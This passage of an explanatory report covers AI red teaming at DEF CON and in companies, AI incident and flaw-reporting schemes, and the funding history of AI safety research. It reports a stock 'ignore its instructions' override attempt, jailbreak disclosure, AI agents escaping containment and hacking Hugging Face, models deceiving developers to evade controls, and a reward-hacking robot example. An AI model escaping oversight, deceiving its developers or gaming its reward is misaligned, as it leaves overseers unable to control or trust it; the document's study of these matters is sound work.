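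The success rates cover only conversations that participants submitted, which they did once they believed they had succeeded. The 76% therefore means that judges accepted about three in four claims of a wrong calculation, not that the models got three in four sums wrong. According to the slides, judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions. That is 42%, but the slides give 45.39%, perhaps because some submissions never got a verdict. (ITPro Today gives 2,702 as the total number of submissions.) Accepted submissions made up 15% of all 17,469 conversations.

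Even that figure doesn't describe any particular product, because the organisers kept the models anonymous and the models differed widely. Some companies sent research models with little safety training, and others sent systems with extra layers of protection. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, called the agreements with the companies "more constraining than I'd like", according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*.

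The judges also had to decide what counted as a failure. One participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some judges thought this was a remark about the usefulness of medicine. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, thought it ranked people, since "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly". Security teams rarely have this problem, because they can tell whether they got into a server.

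The most useful finding was that people with no hostile intent can mislead a chatbot by accident. Telling the model to ignore its instructions, a familiar trick, failed in all 580 attempts, according to ITPro Today. Questions that contained a mistake worked much better. When somebody asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, the chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. The final report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that "innocent actors may accidentally socially engineer the model" into telling them what they want to hear. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompts and more about chatbots that confirm their users' misconceptions.

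The 2024 event was more like security work. CSET (2024) describes participants practising how to report flaws in a single model, rather than hunting for one-off prompts across several. *To Err is AI* (2024) records that 495 people tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 flaw reports. A panel that included the model's own safety staff paid out $7,400 for reports showing that the model's documentation needed correcting. Testers had a definite standard because they could compare the model's behaviour with what its developer had said about it.

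### From voluntary pledge to classified test

Before the 2023 event, the White House had obtained voluntary commitments to adversarial testing from leading AI companies. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". As Singh and colleagues quote it, the definition also lists harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse, so an ethicist, a machine learning researcher and a security specialist could each find their own concern in it.

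Developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health had to share their red-team results with the government. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the start of this requirement in January 2024. A bill published by the Senate Commerce Committee defined red teaming even more loosely, as "structured adversarial testing efforts of an artificial intelligence system". In May 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to disclose what adversarial testing they do.

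The American duty lasted less than fifteen months. Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that brought back government testing in a much narrower form. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies are to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. Companies can volunteer to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

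The White House completed its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The day before, a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) had asked for its release. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the testing would involve people acting as opponents and how much would be automated scoring.

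The 2023 definition of red teaming covered discrimination, which a benchmark of cyber skills does not measure. This change came about because a new president ended the old rules along with most of his predecessor's AI policy. He would presumably have done so however people defined red teaming, so security specialists should not be credited with the change.

### Objections and replies

Security specialists' main objection to AI red teaming is that it doesn't model a real opponent. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on the older cybersecurity practice. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, and no cybersecurity paper did. None of the AI papers reported agreeing on terms beforehand, scanning the wider system or analysing its vulnerabilities. Sinha and colleagues argue that a real attacker takes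 the easiest way in, whether or not it goes through the AI. They want the two groups to merge, with AI teams adopting rules of engagement, proper threat models and security's procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, because researchers tend to write up what is new and leave out the paperwork. CSET also cites Google's and NVIDIA's descriptions of red teams that do test for model theft and tampering with training. Some people reject the merger because they think AI differs too much from other software. They want separate bug bounties and reporting centres, and they expect security's procedures to impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing. Arati Prabhakar, then the White House science adviser, took a similar view at DEF CON, saying that AI red teaming was about "how human beings interact with the technology".

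Sinha and colleagues have the better argument for an agent like the one in the invented hospital, because the damage depended on permissions outside the model. But their procedures would not have helped the DEF CON judges decide about the doctors. They partly accept this, and advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists when social harms are in scope. They also have a professional stake in the answer, since the two lead authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the Federation of American Scientists has since suggested as an independent assessor under the 2026 order.

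Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, are more concerned about the testers. They compare red teaming with the early years of content moderation, when social media companies relied on their own engineers' sense of what was harmful and underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. Companies later moved much of the moderation to contractors, whose workers had less protection. An AI tester may have to spend the day imagining what a trafficker or a harasser would ask for, and then read the answers. Skilled testers elicit more disturbing material and so have to read more of it. Content moderators have developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress from such exposure, but Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there was little research on AI testers when they wrote.

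Public events partly answer the complaint that company engineers see too little of the world. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company can't red-team at scale by itself and needs people from different backgrounds. Such people can help because a model's safeguards can be weaker in some languages than in others. IMDA (2026), the government agency that ran a 2026 challenge in Singapore, reported one comparison in which testers needed 58 techniques and just over an hour to get protected information from a model in English, but only one plain question in Khmer. Gillespie and colleagues see a problem with this solution too, because it can mean asking people from marginalised groups to explain their own mistreatment, often without pay. Singh and colleagues add that the public usually gets to test a finished product and has no say in whether or how a company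 builds it.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that companies test models but neglect the systems around them, including the users, the other software and the organisation in charge. They would start red teaming before development begins, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. After launch, a team would watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and for second-order effects such as changes in how people behave.

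This is close to the military idea of challenging a plan, but it also covers most of what a risk department does. A company would still have to decide who does which part. Majumdar and colleagues admit that suitable tools are lacking and that security's methods may not transfer to systems whose output varies by chance. A developer could also argue that testing the model is efficient, because one model may be used in thousands of products and one repair can help them all. That is a good argument for testing models first, though it doesn't apply to faults in the software around them.

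These criticisms are less independent than they look, because Majumdar and Pendleton belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which produced *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* with the research institute Data & Society.

### Inside the organisations

The best evidence on day-to-day red teaming comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people in China, mostly testers, engineers or researchers. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, when any serious finding meant expensive changes and a late launch.

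Some managers discouraged red teams from succeeding. One tester at an outside firm recalled that on the fifth day the boss hinted that they "needed to let the blue team win". When another group found that it could reach the back end of a weather prediction system and pause its sensors, the managers were furious and ordered the group to stop. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

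In some of these workplaces, red teaming had become a compliance task. A risk specialist who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. Someone at a social media company said the team never discussed anything beyond its assigned keywords. An engineer at a shopping platform said regulators would go after the worst offender, so the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the work was supposed to protect, the answers ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of the interviewee's own platform.

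The interviews also support the worries about working conditions. Most companies offered no formal psychological help. One woman said managers gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, because men who disliked it left or got other work. Automated tools might spare people some of this work, but 11 of 15 interviewees had hoped for such tools and then decided not to rely on them. One pointed out that somebody has to label the harmful material before a tool can learn to recognise it.

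With only 17 participants, recruited partly through one another, the study can't show how common any of this is. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The keyword lists are probably due largely to Chinese content rules, and companies elsewhere may not use anything similar. Pressure to launch on time is less likely to be specific to China.

### Money, recognition and slow harms

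The name "red teaming", borrowed from the military, brought people and money to the testing of language models. About 2,500 people queued in the corridors of DEF CON before the doors opened, and an event billed as quality assurance would probably not have drawn such a queue. In 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs attack contests, held one with the UK's AI Security Institute that offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 of the attempts succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The name also gave testing a place in law and, for a time, put discriminatory output on the same federal list as misuse.

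Companies would have paid for much of this testing anyway. Gillespie and colleagues note that business customers want chatbots that don't make things up, and that the first company to control its model could win the market. Nobody has shown how much of the spending depended on calling the work "red teaming".

Red teaming is poorly suited to finding harm that builds up slowly. Conversations at DEF CON averaged 9.4 messages, counting the model's replies, and a participant scored when a single conversation went wrong. Suppose the hospital's agent files one letter in 2,000 under the wrong patient when it is new, and one in 200 a year later because clinics have changed their forms. At 200 letters a day, the errors rise from one every ten days to one a day. No attacker is involved, and a red team that tested the agent before launch could easily have missed the problem. A red team would find it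 even harder to detect that a person has gradually stopped checking a chatbot's advice, because each conversation may look fine.

The word may be only one reason for this gap. To study slow harms, researchers need months of records from real users, which raises privacy problems and gives companies a reason to refuse to share them. Experts may also consider other dangers more urgent, as Saeri's panel did when it rated overreliance on AI among the less severe risks. Companies may also already study slow harms by monitoring ordinary use under another name.

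Chowdhury and her co-authors, who included employees of Google and Cohere, reported in 2024 that ordinary users could accidentally cause a model to produce bad outputs. The rule at the time required companies to share the results of red-team tests. A company that followed a thousand ordinary users for a year would have learned more about this problem than it would from such tests, but it probably wouldn't have called the study red teaming, and so might not have had to report it.

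## Incident reports and vulnerability disclosure

Professions disagree over what belongs in a report when an AI system fails in a test or in ordinary use. Product safety specialists record the event and the harm it caused. Security specialists record the weakness, who could exploit it, and how many people already know about it. Compliance staff record whether the event triggered a legal duty to report.

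People in AI policy and computer security define "incident" differently. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system harms health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. If harm could plausibly follow but hasn't yet, it calls the event a hazard. In computer security, *Mind the Gap—the Growing Disconnect Between Established Vulnerability Disclosure and AI Security* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) explains, an incident is anything that actually or potentially jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. By that definition, a stolen password counts even if the thief never uses it, but a chatbot that gives a child dangerous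 advice doesn't count if nobody tampered with it.

### Secrecy and publication

Security specialists handle new flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, or goes through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. If the vendor confirms the flaw, it reserves a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that dates from 1999. The two sides agree on a period of silence while the vendor writes a patch, and then they publish. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) calls the days between reservation and publication, when the vendor knows about the flaw and the public does not, the "disclosure gap."

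Publishing before there is a patch warns users, but it also informs attackers. Suppose that attackers who already know about a flaw do harm *k* each week, that publication would bring in others who do a further *n*, and that users who have been warned could avoid a share *s* of the total. Early publication then reduces harm only if

$$(k+n)(1-s)<k$$

A trick for getting past home security cameras might lead to two burglaries a week (*k*). If publishing it would lead newcomers to commit eight more (*n*), and warnings would prevent half of all these burglaries, publication raises the weekly total from two to five. If burglars already use the trick widely, so that *k* is nine and *n* is one, publication lowers the total from nine to five.

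Incident databases normally publish their entries so that people can learn from past harm. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws in June 2025, and the four largest differ in much the same way as the professions do. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (over 4,500 entries) and the non-profit AI Incident Database (over 1,000) draw on news stories and research papers. Both cover ethical harms, but neither describes incidents in a way that lets others reproduce them. AIRD (over 2,000) and the bug bounty site huntr (over 1,500) take submissions from people who find flaws. Their entries are reproducible but leave out ethical harms. LVE, an academic collection with 36 entries, covers ethical harms and has reproducible entries.

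### The dispute over the OECD's form

The OECD wanted a single form that any country could use. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal on product recalls, and its AI Incidents Monitor. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that they thought necessary. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

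None of the four sources was a vulnerability database, and none of the 29 criteria covers an attacker's abilities. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a commentary on the OECD's website by two of the *Mind the Gap* researchers, warns that these omissions could stop security specialists from adopting the form. Standards bodies were already considering building on it.

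The commentary's main example is a facial recognition system that fails to recognise people with certain facial features as human. That may harm those people, though nobody intended it. But if the same software runs in a home security camera, a burglar could alter his features so that the camera ignores him. Preventing a repeat then depends on how easy the disguise is, how many people know about it, how common the camera is and whether other products share its components.

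Here is an invented burglary of this kind, recorded both ways. The first column of answers follows the OECD's mandatory fields, and the second contains what a security team would want to know.

| Question | Safety form | Security form |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A camera sent no alert during a burglary | Make-up in a certain pattern stops the software from detecting a face |
| What was the AI's part in it? | Contributing factor | The burglar deceived the model and did not break into the camera's network |
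| What harm followed? | A family lost jewellery | No field |
| What is the evidence? | Police report and video | Instructions that work in nine attempts out of ten |
| What does an attacker need? | No required field | Make-up and ten minutes, with no access to the software |
| Who knows the trick? | No field | About 40 members of a closed forum |
| What else is at risk? | No required field | Three other brands with the same software |

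Even if someone filled in the safety form perfectly, the makers of the other three brands would not learn that their cameras have the same weakness. Two optional fields come close to what a security team needs, one for wrongful use of the system and one for steps to reproduce the incident. But the OECD intends to use the form for its public monitor, where burglars could use detailed steps to exploit the weakness.

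The security form has no place for the family. It also gives a poor idea of the scale of the harm, because burglars who use the make-up on 200 houses cause 200 incidents but exploit only one vulnerability. When the camera fails without a disguise, a security analyst may find no attacker and close the file, whereas the safety form has optional fields for the people affected and for violations of their rights. The commentary concedes that demanding details of an attack would be just as unhelpful in a report about human rights or an accident with a robot.

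The accident and the attack may also come from the same defect. If a database publishes the facial features that the camera misses, people with those features can buy a different camera, and burglars can learn which ones to imitate.

The choice of sources seems to reflect a professional frame. The OECD's staff started from product recalls and news about harm, so a criterion that mattered only to security could not have appeared in three of the four sources. They could still have included it among the 19 additions. They may instead have left it out because they wanted a short form for policymakers that anyone could fill in, and they wrote that particular contexts might need further guidelines. However, the OECD framework also lists two security experts among its contributors, Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, who both worked on *Mind the Gap*.

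### Why AI flaws fit the security routine badly

Bieringer and colleagues don't think the existing security routine would work for AI either. A CVE entry usually describes a bug in a particular program, which the vendor can fix. But almost every model can be fooled by some input, so it isn't news that a given model can be. They would rather record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, because there are far too many possible inputs to test.

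Whether a failure matters for security also depends on how the model is used. A vision model that confuses red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but nearly harmless at a supermarket checkout, where it might mix up two kinds of apple. A company may also refuse to share the model or data needed to check a report.

The lack of a fix causes the most trouble, because the period of silence is supposed to end when the patch is ready. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that companies collect harmful inputs and release them in batches. This would give developers time to add other protections, and they could use the inputs to harden their next models. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the same flaw in a public model. For example, if a certain string of text makes a private language model repeat its training data, others can test the string on an open one. An independent body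 would receive the reports and check that the public model behaves like the private one. Bieringer and colleagues would prefer not to leave this role to one government, and point to April 2025, when American funding for the CVE list was running out.

They call the use of existing methods "doomed to fail", which is too strong, because several of their own remedies adapt existing methods. One is a list of a system's components, modelled on the lists that software companies already use.

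Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, are more willing to borrow from security. They summarise a proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy to extend disclosure from vulnerabilities to flaws of every kind, such as bad mental health advice. The proposal builds on an earlier one by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. A standard report would list the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's output, the report would also include how often the bad output appears, since the same prompt can fail once and work the next time.

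Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and would pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new coordination centre would send each report to everyone affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. The centre would tell the public after a delay.

At present, how a company handles a reported AI problem depends largely on whether it considers the problem a security matter. Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The policies most consistently covered problems such as data access and model theft, and most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. Yet most of the 320 AI incidents they reviewed concerned harmful content.

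Companies mainly invite reports about problems that security teams know how to handle. Cost could explain this as well as professional background does. A vendor can fix a flaw that leaks customer data and pay for the report once, but if it offered to pay for every jailbreak, it might never stop paying.

Where companies do accept jailbreak reports, the secrecy can be worse than in ordinary software. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, almost all of these programmes require researchers to sign agreements that stop them from ever telling governments or other developers what they find. Coordinated disclosure also requires researchers to stay silent, but only until a set date.

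### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. Bieringer and colleagues object that this duty, in Article 55, defines incidents by their harm and impact and leaves out their security causes. A European regulator could therefore learn that a model contributed to a death without learning how an attacker got it to do so.

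California's law, SB 53, has a much narrower definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
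- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Whether an incident qualifies is a compliance officer's question. Another developer couldn't learn from these four items how to check its own model, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will get only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

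In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A security team could have recorded the hack as an exploited vulnerability, and a safety specialist could have recorded it as an event with a victim. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The hack caused no deaths and no billion-dollar loss, so only the law's fourth definition could plausibly have applied.

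Politics explains the high threshold better than any profession's habits do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, now says Newsom should have signed the original. The threshold may not last. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November, the Governor of California's office (2026), in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, cited dozens of recent cases of models escaping test environments and published recommendations that include wider incident reporting.

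A lower threshold would bring in more reports, and officials would have to decide which ones need attention first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the choices California still has to make. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so other states may follow California's choice.

### One form or two systems

According to the commentary on its website, the OECD could add security questions that appear only when relevant, or flag security incidents and let specialists handle them in a separate system that shares the basic data.

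Two systems would let each profession keep its own rules on secrecy. But the person who files the first report may not know that there was an attack. In the invented burglary, the family knows only that the camera failed, so they would report an accident. Nothing on the safety form would prompt anyone to pass the report on. According to the commentary, the two systems would need a clear path from one to the other. Some such links already exist. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, connects to both the AI Incident Database and the main American vulnerability database, but it had only 53 entries in June 2025.

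The closest thing to a single form is FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) presented in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at Anthropic and Google. People filing a report don't have to decide whether a problem is a vulnerability or an incident. Everyone fills in six fields, and the early answers determine which of up to 30 optional fields appear. They can then send the report to developers, security coordinators and incident databases.

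FLARE-AI shows that the professions can agree on a form, but it has not yet shown that the form gets more flaws fixed. When it came out in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Other industries have a longer record of incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers questions such as whether a regulator should run the system and whether people should report near misses. Lessons from these systems may not fully apply to a model that its developer can change overnight.

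A single form for receiving reports, followed by separate decisions about publication, seems better because it doesn't rely on the family to spot the attacker. This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could take 50 flaws that developers have already fixed, give volunteers only what the first witness knew, and have half use a single form and half choose between two. They could then count how many affected developers would have received a usable report, and how many descriptions would have reached the public before the patch.

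## Existential risk research, its funders and its critics in AI ethics

People who think AI could cause human extinction have relied on philosophical arguments and forecasts, because incident databases cannot record a catastrophe that has not happened. A few private donors paid for most of their early research. Many AI ethics researchers believe this work drew attention and money away from people AI systems already harm. Experiments on public opinion give little support to the claim about attention. The claim about money is harder to judge, because funders of the two fields do not report comparable totals.

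### How extinction became a cause for donors

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. Organisations devoted to the problem came much later. In 2000, transhumanists, who want to use technology to fundamentally change the human condition, launched what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience.

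Bostrom's best-known thought experiment is about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it were far more capable than people, it might turn every resource it could reach into paperclips and kill everyone in the process. This could happen even if the machine had no hostility towards people, because its goal takes no account of them.

Effective altruists supplied much of the money for existential risk research. Philosophy students at Oxford and Cambridge started their movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar or hour of work. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on about 60 interviews with effective altruists, transhumanists and people who study existential risk. It describes how the movement ranks causes by importance, tractability (whether money can help) and neglectedness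 (how little others are doing).

A simple calculation shows why extinction can win such a ranking. If a donation of *C* dollars lowers the probability of extinction by Δ*p*, and *N* lives are at stake, the average cost of saving a life is

$$\frac{C}{\Delta p\times N}$$

Suppose that $1 million of research lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, at $125 each, whereas a good malaria charity spends a few thousand dollars to save a life. Longtermists, who think future generations should weigh heavily in such decisions, would also count people who are not yet born. If there could be ten trillion of them, the cost falls to ten cents per life.

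Nobody can measure Δ*p*, though. If the true figure is one in a billion, saving a life costs $125,000 when only living people count, which makes the malaria charity far more cost-effective. When future people count too, the cost is still only $100. The longtermist conclusion holds even if the estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, which may seem like a strength or a reason for suspicion, depending on one's view of such calculations. One effective altruist told Taillandier and colleagues that these large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers".

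Donors also had to decide whose judgement to trust. Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge-fund manager who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI in 2011. He agreed with many of MIRI's views but noticed that few people who ought to know about AI endorsed its work. By 2015 Open Philanthropy, a funder he went on to lead, had made AI risk a priority. He now argued that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

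At first, Karnofsky treated the silence of AI researchers as a reason not to give. Once he stopped regarding them as the relevant experts, he no longer counted their silence against the idea, and spending changed shortly afterward. He also had new information, including *Superintelligence* and an open letter in which many leading AI researchers called for work on keeping AI safe.

### The first grants

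The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published that letter in January 2015, around the time of its Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research, of which it planned to spend about $6 million on a first round of grants. Open Philanthropy reviewed the applications, decided that good proposals would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, from Good Ventures, records the same sum. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who have been Open Philanthropy's main donors.

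The round was broader than its critics might expect. It supported 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). One team at MIRI worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, but others studied the economic effects of AI, human control over weapons, and ways for AI systems to explain their decisions. AI Impacts, which later surveyed thousands of researchers about extinction, received $49,310 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

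Some gaps in the round can be explained by its funding rules, without assuming that anyone considered the under-represented topics unimportant. The institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, and it capped overheads at 15%. Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might have driven away strong applicants from leading institutions. It suggested that this was partly why deep learning, the technique behind today's models, was under-represented.

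### Restating the risk for machine learning researchers

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for readers who found talk of superintelligence too speculative. Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the 2015 applications, and another of the six authors, Paul Christiano, had led one of the winning projects. They described the risk as one of "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and argued that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

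- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it has to tell sweet wrappers from lost phones, but nobody has time to check every decision.
- Safe exploration: it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices and behaves dangerously on a factory floor.

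The vase shows how they turned a philosophical worry into an engineering problem. A designer cannot list everything that the robot should leave alone, but could try to penalise change in general. If *R* is the reward for cleaning, *s*₀ the state of the office at the start and *s*ₜ its state now, the robot could maximise

$$R-\lambda\, d(s_t,s_0)$$

where *d* measures how different the two states are and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Unfortunately, this robot would resist changes that other people make, and might push back a chair that someone has just moved. A better version compares *s*ₜ with the state the office would be in if the robot had done nothing. But a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The measure *d* causes trouble too, because a spinning fan counts as constant or as constantly changing depending on how the designer describes the room.

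Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory. The measure would treat a button that cuts the power to a million homes as one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. A robot penalised this way might also smash a vase to get rid of its ability to smash it later.

A researcher can work on these puzzles without an opinion on human extinction. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) soon turned several of them into small test environments. Two standard algorithms learned to collect the observed reward but did badly on what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had any means of dealing with the difference. Machine learning researchers now had something they could score, as they did with the limit on pixel changes in work on adversarial examples.

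Amodei and colleagues defined an accident broadly enough in 2016 to include a hiring program that rejects women because its designers trained it on poorly chosen CVs. They strongly supported work on fairness, privacy, security and economics, but left it to others. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simplest account of the field covers any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, but that safety researchers don't talk about their field this way. The division may just have been a sensible way to keep the 2016 paper short, but it mattered more once large donors began funding work under the name "AI safety".

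### How the field recruited

In a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how this community sustains itself and spreads its ideas. They call it an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. In an interview on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explains that they began with the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, and looked at who did AI safety work. They also examined websites and interviewed community members. Many had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics.

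The paper describes four ways in which the community keeps going and grows.

The first is online forums and career advice. A student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, discuss it on a web forum and then look for work through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that effective altruists set up. Its job board has listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Members therefore carry shared ideas into companies and public offices that have no formal links to one another.

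The second is forecasting, which gives journalists and officials a number to quote for when AI might reach human ability or how likely it is to kill everyone. Ahmed says the community has also built its own think tanks and polling organisations, which use the same methods to influence policy that established institutions always have.

The third mechanism is research papers. Members post much of their work on forums without peer review and build on one another's ideas quickly, because they think time is short. The fourth is prize competitions, which attract newcomers and signal which questions matter. Effective altruist funders have offered $1.5 million for short arguments about the risks of AI and $100,000 for papers at a single conference symposium.

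This convincingly describes how somebody could enter the field and absorb its framing, though most of it would also apply to a medical charity that funds fellowships, awards prizes and publishes statistics. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety is unusual. Starting from one fund's activities may also have made the field look more uniform than it is. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition than expected to the field's standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

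The lack of outside review is more distinctive. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, and perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. Not everyone joined to be among like-minded people, though. A computer science student told Taillandier and colleagues that the arguments had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but that thinking about the moral value of future people changed his mind. A professor stayed away because safety was a fringe topic and working on it would have cost him his students' funding.

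### The money since 2015

That professor's problem has largely disappeared. Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $14 million to MIRI. The funder, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, more than 800 times its contribution to the first round of grants.

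Individual grants have also grown. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff worked with the Future of Life Institute for months before adding their $1.2 million. In 2026 they approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator.

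Much of the field still depends on Coefficient Giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table based partly on estimates, lists about $550 million in donations for 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from that organisation. Other donors are catching up. For 2026 the bulletin forecasts $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Several governments have also begun to fund their own institutes.

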